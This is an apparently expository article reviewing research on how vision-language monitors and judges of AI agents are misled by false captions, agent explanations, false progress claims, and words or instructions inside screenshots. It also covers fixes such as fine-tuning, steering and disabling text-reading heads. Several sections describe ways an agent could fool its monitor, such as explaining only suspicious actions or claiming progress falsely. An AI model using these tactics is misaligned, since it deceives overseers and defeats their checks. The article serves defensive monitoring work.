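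Text can change a monitor's confidence even when its verdict stays the same. When the decision models kept their original answers, a false description still moved the probability of those answers by an average of 9 percentage points. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues' experiment, InternVL3-8B started out more than 99% confident in 85% of the answers it successfully defended. After four rounds of persuasion, it was that confident in only 39% of them. If a company flags every action above a certain suspicion score, some of these shifts will cause misses, because cases close to the threshold will fall below it.

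The weakness is much smaller in the strongest tested models than the averages suggest, but these models still let through roughly one false claim in nine when the charts are legible. It is less clear whether the best models have improved since 2025, because Claude Sonnet lost only two points on documents that year, and the newer GPT-5.1 did very badly on Lai and Huang's unusual images. The clearest difference is between strong and weak models. A company that saves money by running its monitor on a small model may make it much less resistant to false text.

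### Why models follow the text

Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the balance of training data. Vision-language models usually start from a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of text, and they see far fewer examples with images. Suppose the training set has *N* text-only examples and *M* examples with images. Under certain assumptions, Deng and colleagues derive upper limits on the expected error for both kinds of data, and these limits contain the terms

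$$\text{text only: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \qquad\qquad \text{with images: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the largest possible gap between a model's error on the two kinds of data. With nine text examples for every example with an image, the text limit contains a tenth of the gap and the image limit contains nine tenths of it. Training can therefore leave the model much worse at using images than at using text.

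This explanation is weaker than it looks. An upper limit shows how large an error could be, not how large it is, and the theorem doesn't describe what a model does when the two sources disagree. Deng and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment is also evidence against it, because a thousand extra examples removed most of the effect in two models, and so few examples can hardly change the overall balance of the training data. It seems more likely that the models had rarely been trained on such conflicts.

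Deng and colleagues also report how token order affected one model, Phi-3.5. Putting the text before the image raised the model's text preference ratio, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. The researchers suspect that the model inherited a preference for certain token positions from its underlying language model.

A better predictor of which source the model follows is how easily it can get an answer from each. Deng and colleagues' models tended to follow the text when they were confident in the text-only answer and unsure of the image-only answer, and to follow the image when the opposite was true. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied image quality directly by blurring the image in three steps, then gave it to Qwen3-VL-8B with and without false text.

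| Blur | Correct, image alone | Correct, with false text | Follows the false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 47% | 42% |
| Light | 84% | 40% | 49% |
| Medium | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Strong | 65% | 3% | 85% |

Even with the strongest blur, the model could answer 65% of the questions from the image. With false text beside the image, it answered only 3% correctly. So it isn't enough for the booking company to check that its monitor can usually read a shrunken screenshot. If the screenshot comes with a false summary, a moderate loss of sharpness that would otherwise lower the monitor's hit rate by a few points may eliminate most of it.

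*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) found that models relied on text for easy questions and shifted towards the image for harder ones. In one task, the models had to find the roots of a polynomial from a formula and a graph that disagreed. They mostly followed the formula for straight lines, but increasingly followed the graph as the degree rose. The text didn't state the roots, so it became harder to use at higher degrees, while the roots remained visible in the graph. Despite the apparent contradiction with the earlier study, models in both leaned towards the source that gave them an answer with less work. An agent's summary states the result outright, so it will nearly always be that source.

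### Seeing the evidence without using it

A model that gives a false answer may still have read the image correctly. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill a gap in a sentence about a picture. In their example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the missing word is the game the women are playing. A language model that sees only the sentence guesses volleyball. The researchers then used separate questions to test whether the vision-language model could see the soccer game, identify who was playing which game, and reject the false pairings.

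When four small models stuck with the wrong guess, they still recognised the right object 64–93% of the time and the right pairings 74–89% of the time. They rejected the false pairings in only 16–30% of these cases, compared with 53–61% of the cases where the image had corrected the guess. However, the correct answer was "yes" to every question about seeing and "no" to every question about rejecting, so a model that says yes too readily would produce part of this pattern. That habit would also be a fault in a monitor, which must be able to reject the claims in a summary.

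Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. They presented each false description by itself and asked whether it was true of the image, and the decision models rejected 86.5% of them. When a description they had rejected accompanied a task, the models still got the task wrong 21.5% of the time. Some of these errors may have had other causes, but telling the models to look at the image first reduced the error rate to 14.7%, so the descriptions must have contributed. Even if the booking company's monitor reads the red rows correctly, the company can't assume that it will use them in its verdict.

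Researchers have also looked for where in the network text overrides the image. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (ICML 2026) introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a set of images paired with contradictory statements, and compares two open models. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of the conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. The researchers used a method called the logit lens to translate each model's internal state after each layer into the answer it would give if it stopped there. LLaVA's answer settled around the middle of the network, while Qwen's changed abruptly in the late layers.

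The researchers then replaced the output of the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately, at these points. This flipped 73.3% of the answers in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. Qwen's preference for text seems to be concentrated in a few places, while LLaVA's is spread across the network and harder to remove. The blocks favoured text only when a contradictory statement was present, so they amplify the statement's influence but don't create a preference for text on their own. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, also found that models differ in which source they favour and that particular attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, can shift the balance.

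### Warnings and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to rely on the image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues added this instruction to the system prompt of four commercial models, and it recovered 4 to 9 percentage points of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rose from 27.4% to 36.0%, so it still failed most of the questions it could answer without the misleading message. Deng and colleagues gained 4 to 6 points with a similar instruction on two open models. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out, but the company shouldn't count on it.

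Fine-tuning worked much better. Deng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only questions, image questions without extra text, and image questions with true, false or irrelevant text. The table gives the accuracy on new questions about photographs.

| Model | No text | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B before | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% |
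| LLaVA-NeXT-7B after | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B before | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B after | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% |

False text now lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by less than two points. With true text, however, both models became about five or six points less accurate than before, probably because they had learned to rely on it less. The text-only examples were important because a model trained without them could learn to reject all text. The training carried over well to web pages, where LLaVA's average accuracy across true, false and irrelevant text rose from 46% to 72%, but on mathematical figures it rose by less than one point. A company that fine-tunes a monitor should therefore train it on conflicts from the kind of evidence it will inspect, such as test reports, and not expect much from training on photographs.

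The loss on true text can be larger than this. Li, Wang and colleagues found that general models gained 10 points on average with accurate descriptions, while five of the eight decision models became less accurate, including TypeSafe Jev, which lost 19 points. In these models, some of the resistance to false text came from a tradeoff with accuracy on true text. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who writes the text. It may well be worthwhile for a summary written by the agent under review, but the same monitor might also ignore a reliable log that records the failures.

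*MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to ignore captions that are true but don't contain the answer. Before training, adding such a caption made seven open models get between 3.4% and 13.6% of their previously correct answers wrong. Shuffled words, filler or another image's caption of the same length did less harm, so the caption's content was responsible. The effect was larger for charts than for photographs. Training reduced these errors by 29–51% and lowered scores on standard tests by only 0.1 points. This is relevant when an agent writes a detailed, accurate summary that leaves out the failures, but it doesn't show that the models would resist a summary that denies those failures.

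### Steering the model's internals

Pan and colleagues change the model while it runs, without any training. They run it three times on each conflicting image and text, with the image alone, the text alone and both. They then copy one attention head's output from the image-only or text-only run into the run with both, and measure how much the answer changes. Ten examples were enough to identify the heads that influence whether the model follows the image or the text.

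In these heads, they add a number *s* to the attention strength of every image token and subtract it from that of every token in the accompanying text. The model exponentiates the strengths before turning them into weights, so the ratio between an image token's weight and a text token's weight becomes

$$\frac{\tilde{w}_{\text{image}}}{\tilde{w}_{\text{text}}} = e^{2s}\,\frac{w_{\text{image}}}{w_{\text{text}}}$$

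With *s* = 1, the image tokens gain a factor of about 7.4 relative to the text. A negative *s* would favour the text. Pan and colleagues report control in both directions across several benchmarks. To keep the benefit of accurate text, they also built a version that compares the model's image-only and text-only answers and applies a large *s* only when they disagree. The CLEVR-CONFLICT researchers achieved control in both directions by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state.

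Steering requires access to the model's internals, so the company can't use it on commercial models available only through a provider's interface. Those models resist false text best. A steered open model would be worth using for this purpose only if it outperformed an unsteered GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Steering the monitor towards the image also treats "image" and "trustworthy" as the same thing. A tool's log reaches the monitor as text even if it is the best evidence available, and a screenshot may contain words that the agent put there. The monitor would then give less weight to the log and more to the agent's words. Words in images can mislead models even without such steering. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that false signs in photographs pulled the location guesses of all 20 models tested towards the wrong place.

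## Explanations that argue for a verdict

In most of the caption experiments, a model answered a question about an image while false text pointed to a wrong answer. A monitor instead has to accept or reject an answer the agent has already given, usually with reasons. The booking agent, for instance, might admit the two red rows but explain that both tests cover a payment page the company no longer uses.

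JUPE, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how much an explanation alone can change a judge's verdict on somebody else's answer.

### How JUPE isolates the explanation

Cai and colleagues drew about 300 questions from each of six public collections of medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. They dropped every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong when using extended reasoning and sampled 180 of the rest. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, tried to answer these correctly and got 96 wrong. The same model deliberately wrote wrong answers to another 70 easy questions, for a total of 250 questions.

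Each judge saw the image, the question, the proposed answer and at most one explanation, but no answer key. It chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and either "incorrect" label counts as a rejection. If the judge is treated as a monitor, its hit rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it rejects.

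The explanations were 80–100 words long. For the plain justification, GPT-5.4 mini looked at the image and the answer and explained why the answer was right. The reasoning trace was the text it produced while working out its answer. For deliberate persuasion, it rewrote the trace using 41 persuasion techniques, with two versions for each. As controls, the judges also saw generic filler and a reasoning trace from another question in the same field.

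The table gives the averages for the 14 judges, six commercial and eight open. The sign of *c* here is the reverse of JUPE's, so a positive change means that judges became less willing to reject.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.39 | +0.04 |
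| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | −0.95 | +0.05 |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a reasoning trace and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. Even without any added text, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. But the explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed firm. Of the wrong answers that a judge had labelled "definitely incorrect", it accepted 36–39% when an explanation was attached, compared with 10% when filler was attached.

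### What makes an explanation work

Filler made the judges slightly stricter, so extra words or a careful tone can't explain the leniency. The judges became more lenient only when the explanation supported the particular answer. A trace about a different question more than doubled the rejections of right answers. A monitor may therefore raise many false alarms if a software fault attaches the wrong summary to a screenshot.

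Persuasive language added nothing on average. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections. The judges also disagreed about which techniques worked best. A filter that looks for pushy or manipulative wording would therefore miss much of the problem. However, nobody adjusted the persuasive texts in response to a judge's verdicts, so an adaptive attacker might still do better than an honest writer.

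A plain justification lowered rejection of wrong answers by 20.9 points on the pictures that invite false descriptions, but by only 8.2 points on charts, which are closer to a page of test results. In six open judges, the effect grew by roughly half when the explanation and answer were written as one continuous response instead of two labelled fields. Agents usually write their summaries as continuous text, so the booking company should test its monitor with summaries in that form.

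Asking the same six judges to reason before giving a label didn't solve the problem. The judges rated how likely each answer was to be right on a scale from 0 to 100. Wrong answers with a plain justification averaged 70 when the judges didn't reason first and 73 when they did. The judges had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and a large model trained to reason might do better.

### Two judges that did not follow the pattern

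The averages hide large differences between judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no text | With plain justification | Change in *c* | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | −0.04 | +0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | +0.06 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | +0.39 | +0.21 |
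| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | +0.77 | +0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 27.1% | +1.01 | −0.06 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter when given any explanation, and filler had the same effect as a real argument, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered little. This could be because it is a stronger model, but the test settings may also have helped. Cai and colleagues set each model's reasoning to the lowest level its provider offered, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have reasoned more than the others.

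GPT-5.6 Luna is a less reassuring exception. Without an explanation, it rejected 28.1% of wrong answers and 22.6% of right ones, which is close to guessing. Explanations helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, but so did filler text, and it's unclear why. On a separate set of everyday photographs, plain explanations lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

### Easy questions and a red box

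Some judges might accept a wrong answer because they can't work out the right one. The 70 easy questions test this, since the judges answered 93.2% of them correctly when asked directly. On these questions, the judges rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was attached, but only 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet its rejection rate fell from 86.4% to about 80%.

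Even without an explanation, a judge that could answer every question correctly still accepted about one in seven wrong answers. So if the booking company tests its monitor by asking it to count the failed tests in a screenshot, a perfect score doesn't show that the monitor will reject every false count.

Cai and colleagues also used the everyday photographs to test a visual aid. They drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named, and told the judges that the box marked the visual evidence. The box correctly surrounded the named object even when the answer was wrong. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 57.5% when given a plain justification, and 50.3% when given the justification and the box. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate hardly changed, but Gemma 3-4B's fell from 69.7% to 24.4%.

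An agent that circles part of a screenshot would have a similar influence, even if everything inside the circle is genuine. The experiment didn't include a box without an explanation, so it can't show how much influence a circle has by itself.

### What the shift means for the threshold

On average, explanations made judges less willing to reject an answer but did not clearly change d′. The 95% confidence intervals for the change in d′ run from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.31, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so it barely reflected the judges' greater reluctance to reject answers.

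Suppose the booking company tunes its monitor on screenshots alone, then starts to pass it the agent's explanations as well. The invented monitor from the measurement section flagged 80 of 100 violations, and its false-alarm rate was 10%. If *c* rises by 0.39 and d′ stays the same, the rates become

$$H = \Phi(0.84 - 0.39) = 0.67, \qquad F = \Phi(-1.28 - 0.39) = 0.05$$

where Φ is the inverse of the function *z* and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. Misses rise from 20 to 33, while false alarms among the 9,900 harmless actions fall from 990 to about 470. The company can undo this by choosing its threshold with the explanations present. It has to measure the shift on its own model, because the change in *c* with a plain justification ranged from −0.12 to +1.01 in JUPE.

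This repair assumes that every action comes with an explanation. If the agent can choose which actions to explain, it can explain only the ones that look bad. On average in JUPE, judges who saw no explanations rejected wrong answers 19.1 points more often than right ones. Going by JUPE's averages, that gap would have shrunk to 6.4 points if only the wrong answers had come with a plain justification. Requiring an explanation in the same format for every action takes this choice away from the agent.

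The monitor also needs a fine enough rating scale. With a plain justification, the judges labelled 41.2% of wrong answers "definitely correct", compared with 32.7% without one. Because that is the top label on a four-label scale, any threshold that catches these answers also flags every other answer.

### A preference for the fuller answer

An explanation can also win approval just by containing more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. It defines informativeness as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through facts, context, examples or explanations. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and the researchers then compared the judges' choices with those of human annotators.

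As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Guessing would give 50%. Zou and colleagues call the difference between these two rates informativeness bias. It was 59 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same benchmark.

Longer answers tend to be more informative, so the researchers repeated the comparison with pairs of similar length. The bias fell to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A word limit on agent summaries would therefore remove only part of the effect.

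Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark by only one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%. A judge can do well on this benchmark without the image. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have beaten GPT-4o. Blank images had a larger effect in JUPE. Across 11 judges, when no explanation was present, they cut the gap between how often wrong answers and right answers were rejected from 16.7 to 5.6 points. So the judges do use images, but their accuracy on a test set where detailed answers are usually right won't show how little they rely on them. The same problem arises in an agent's everyday work, because most of its detailed success reports are true.

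Zou and colleagues also found cases where a judge preferred a false answer that it could have refuted. In one, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name isn't visible in the photograph. One answer says this, while the other gives a name and claims that it is written on a bench. When asked the question directly, the model replied that the image doesn't reveal the name, but as a judge it chose the answer with the invented name.

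The study gives examples of this but doesn't report how often it happens. The judges' instructions may also have contributed, since they called for helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy. A monitor's instructions shouldn't reward detail at all. BIRCH, the judging method Zou and colleagues propose, reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

### Judges that see correctly and judge wrongly

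Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges fail to use what they can see. They took correct responses to questions about images and changed a visual detail in the text, such as a colour, a number or a position, while keeping the rest fluent and logical. They counted an error when a judge scored the altered response at least as high as the correct one. To find out whether the judge had misread the image, they then asked it about the image directly.

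| Judge | All errors | Misread the image | Read the image correctly but judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

For both untrained judges, more than half of the errors came after the judge had correctly answered a direct question about the image. That question only approximates what the judge perceived, because a model might read an image correctly when asked about it but misread it when it comes with a confident false description. Either way, a monitor would reach the wrong verdict.

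The judges picked out the correct response more than 80% of the time when the altered response also contained bad reasoning, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. They seem to have relied on bad reasoning as a sign of error, and a monitor would not have that sign when an agent misreads one number but reasons well from there.

To train judges out of this, Park and colleagues built a set of about 3,000 examples. Each contains a correct response, one with a visual error, and one with both a visual error and bad reasoning. The judge has to rank them in that order. Its reward works out as

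$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{3}$$

so a perfect ranking earns 1, one swapped pair earns ⅔, and a complete reversal earns 0. The model writes several verdicts on the same three responses, and training makes the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely.

Training cut Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3% and nearly halved the errors it made after reading the image correctly. The test used the same kind of altered responses as the training data, so errors of other kinds may fall less. The gains were smaller on a general benchmark for judges, where the correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.47 for Flex-Judge and from 0.42 to 0.46 for a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

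The altered responses probably don't account for all of this improvement, because training Flex-Judge on ordinary pairs of good and bad responses also raised the correlation, from 0.404 to 0.454. Pairs with the altered responses raised it to 0.458, and the ranking reward raised it to 0.476. Park and colleagues don't report how the ordinary pairs affected errors made after a correct reading, the figure that matters most for a monitor. A company that can fine-tune its monitor could build similar sets of three from its own test reports, and should include ordinary pairs as a comparison.

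### From judging answers to monitoring agents

The benchmarks resemble a monitor's work in that they include an image, a claim about it, and supporting text from whoever made the claim. But JUPE's judges saw a single image and a short explanation, while a monitor may see dozens of screenshots along with the agent's actions. More than half of the answers in JUPE's main set were also wrong, whereas violations are rare in monitoring.

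*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer to these conditions. It used 800 records of agents working on websites, and a language model rewrote the agents' reasoning while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Nine judges decided whether the agent had completed its task. When the new reasoning contained false claims of progress, the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o and the small open model GLM-4.1V accepted as complete rose by 20–30 percentage points. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it rose by about 7.5 points. Changes that only made the reasoning sound more confident added 5–10 points. As in JUPE, the content of the text generally affected verdicts more than its tone.

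The problem also occurs with text. When *Gaming the Judge* replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, false claims of progress still raised the rate at which GPT-4o accepted failures by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found a similar pattern in judges of factual and mathematical answers. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, while strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence but could still be misled. Converting the booking company's screenshots to text would therefore not protect its monitor.

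Monitors may also be too lenient when nobody has tampered with the record. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had models from more than 13 families judge ordinary agents on websites, desktop computers and a simulated robot. Some models detected as few as half of the failures. The leniency persisted across more than 28 ways of asking for a score, and it was worse when the judge could answer only "success" or "failure". It also grew with the capability gap between the agent and the judge, which is a reason not to pair a strong agent with a weak monitor.

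Honest explanations deserve as much attention as deceptive ones. In JUPE's main set, the wrong answers were sincere mistakes, and plain justifications for them did as much damage on average as deliberate persuasion. An agent that has misread a test report will explain its conclusion well because the explanation follows from the misreading.

Honest explanations are also useful, so removing them has a drawback. In JUPE, they nearly halved the rejections of correct answers. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agent's original reasoning lowered the share of actually completed tasks that o4-mini recognised by about 13 points. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect of false progress claims from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o. But judges that accepted fewer failures generally rejected more successes as well, so much of the apparent protection came from a stricter threshold.

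The booking company can collect honest explanations from its agent's past work, including cases in which the agent was confidently wrong. The mistaken explanations are especially useful for testing because the agent wrote them in the style the monitor will see. The company should keep them separate from texts written to deceive, so that a good result on one kind can't hide a bad result on the other.

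## Writing inside the evidence: false labels and instructions

Even if the booking company withheld the agent's summary and explanation from its monitor, the monitor would still receive misleading text, because a screenshot of test results is mostly words. A green success banner might appear above the two red rows, or the error list might repeat something a customer typed into a booking form.

Words like these can affect a verdict in two ways. A false label can make the monitor mistake the page for a report of a successful run. An instruction can change how the monitor acts on what it sees, so it may detect both failures and still approve the update because it treats a sentence on the page as an order. Sharper images and better reading help against false labels, but better reading also makes the monitor better at reading instructions.

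To tell which effect caused a wrong approval, the company can ask the monitor afterwards how many tests failed. If it answers "none", the label probably misled it. If it answers "two", it may have followed an instruction, but Park and colleagues' judges also misjudged images they had read correctly, without any instruction. The company should therefore rerun the same cases with the instruction replaced by a plain statement of the same length in the same position. If the wrong approvals disappear, the monitor was following the instruction.

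### From an apple to 1,162 photographs

Research on false labels began with CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that matches images with text. CLIP turns a picture and a piece of text into vectors that point in similar directions when the two belong together. To classify a photograph, it compares the image vector $v$ with the vector $t_y$ of each candidate label $y$ and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity:

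$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{v \cdot t_y}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_y \rVert}$$

According to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), CLIP's developer Alec Radford noticed that the model was learning to read, and proposed attacks with written words once it became clear that CLIP used them to classify images. In one example, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. The written word moved the image's vector closer to the vector for "iPod". Many later vision-language models reused CLIP's image encoder, so the weakness persisted beyond the original model.

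*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest collection of real photographs for testing this. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, producing 1,162 images. The researchers also made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's colour, and a synthetic copy by typing the word back in. Because all three versions show the same scene, any difference in the answers comes from the writing.

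Across 99 image-text matching models like CLIP, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the handwritten word was present. A second test asked 12 vision-language models whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct, clean note | Correct, handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
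| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |

As with false captions beside an image, the strongest models lost little accuracy, and some small ones did hardly better than chance. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably more resistant. But a clock next to a sticky note is still easy to recognize, while the booking company's monitor has to notice two small red labels under a large banner, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture.

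The synthetic copies are useful for building a test set because typing words into images takes much less work than photographing handwritten ones. For the vision-language models, typed words did about as much damage overall as handwritten ones, and the two versions gave the same result on 81% of the images on average. The company can therefore estimate an overall rate from edited screenshots, but a particular edited screenshot may not behave like its real counterpart.

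### Which design choices made models vulnerable

Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten matching models with the same architecture but different training sets, and the models' accuracy on the handwritten words ranged from 68% to 92%. The weakness can spread when one model filters another's training data. A model trained on an unfiltered collection of web images scored 88.7%, while one trained only on the images that OpenAI's CLIP rated as a good match for their captions scored 71.2%. This is likely because CLIP rates an image highly when the words of the caption appear in it, so the filter selects examples that reward reading the text in an image.

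Scores also depended on the model's architecture. With the same training data, models trained with a newer method called SigLIP averaged 75.8%, while CLIP models averaged 69.0%. Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable. An encoder with 32 × 32 pixel patches scored 74.7%, while three of the four with 14 × 14 pixel patches scored 62–63%. Large patches make small letters harder to tell apart, so some of this apparent resistance may just be poor reading. The size of the matching model made no clear difference.

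Vision-language models with larger language models usually resisted misleading text better. LLaVA 1.6's score rose from 58% to 85% when its language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the larger versions were also better at reading text in images. So a model can become more resistant without getting worse at reading. The exception is Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters but did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

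In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with a more resistant one, keeping the language model and the training the same. They found no clear gain in resistance, and overall performance fell.

### Switching off the heads that carry words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the encoder itself in *Dyslexify*. To find where CLIP encoders process writing, they first trained simple classifiers on the encoder's internal state after each layer, one to name the object in the image and one to name the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention heads added the information about the word, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

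They pasted text at a known place in 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little writing. For each head *h*, they then measured how much of its attention went to the patches with text:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_{h,j}(x)}{\sum_{j} A_{h,j}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,j}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch *j* of image *x*. The class token is an extra token in which the encoder collects information about the whole image. Most heads did not attend especially to the text, but a few had very high scores.

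Dyslexify switches off heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. It keeps the change if accuracy improves on images with misleading words, and otherwise skips the head. The search ends when accuracy on clean images would fall by a percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. In the five encoders tested, this switched off between 8 of 144 heads and 29 of 288.

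Dyslexify raised accuracy by 17–22 points on a set of ordinary photographs with false labels typed over them, and lowered it by less than one point on clean versions. Hufe and colleagues also tried the method on a medical model that classifies skin lesions. False labels cut the model's accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4%.

The treatment makes the encoders worse at reading text. On a standard test of word recognition, the treated encoders lost between 8 and 30 points. The smallest one fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in the easier version. Hufe and colleagues recommend the treated models only where false labels are a greater danger than unread text.

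They also report a much simpler method, in which a standard text detector finds the words in each image and a filter blurs them before the encoder processes it. This beat Dyslexify on all five encoders, by 2 to 11 points, with almost no loss on clean images. Blurring has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once, but a company that checks a few thousand screenshots a day would hardly notice the extra computation.

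Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published a more refined search in July 2026. Attention alone shows where a head looks, but not what it takes from there. Liu and colleagues therefore choose random directions in the space of a head's output, on the assumption that some of them will line up with a concept such as "written word". For each direction *u*, they calculate how much the output along *u* would grow if the head paid slightly more attention to patch *j*:

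$$\frac{\partial F_i(u)}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,\bigl(V_j(u) - F_i(u)\bigr)$$

$F_i(u)$ is the head's present output along *u* at token *i*, $V_j(u)$ is what patch *j* contributes in that direction, and $s_{ij}$ is the attention strength before the model turns it into the weight $A_{ij}$. A patch therefore counts only if the head attends to it and finds more of the concept there than it finds on average. The researchers paste text into unlabelled images and compare the average positive value on patches with text, $M_{\text{text}}$, with the average on the other patches, $M_{\text{rest}}$:

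$$\text{score} = \frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}} + M_{\text{rest}}}$$

They switch off heads whose score is at least one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. The search takes less than a minute and doesn't need labelled examples of attacks.

In five CLIP encoders, the method raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 36 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. With the same small amount of data, it beat Dyslexify by an average of about 6 points. In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reported a further version in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, with improvements of up to 46.9% and a similar loss on clean images.

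The gains nearly vanish in complete vision-language models. Liu and colleagues applied the July method to the encoders of seven such models and tested them on questions about objects in pictures with false labels. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 70.1% to 71.7% and Gemma 3 12B's from 48.2% to 49.8%, while InternVL3.5-14B's stayed at 53.1%. The paper's abstract calls these gains substantial, but for a builder they are effectively close to zero.

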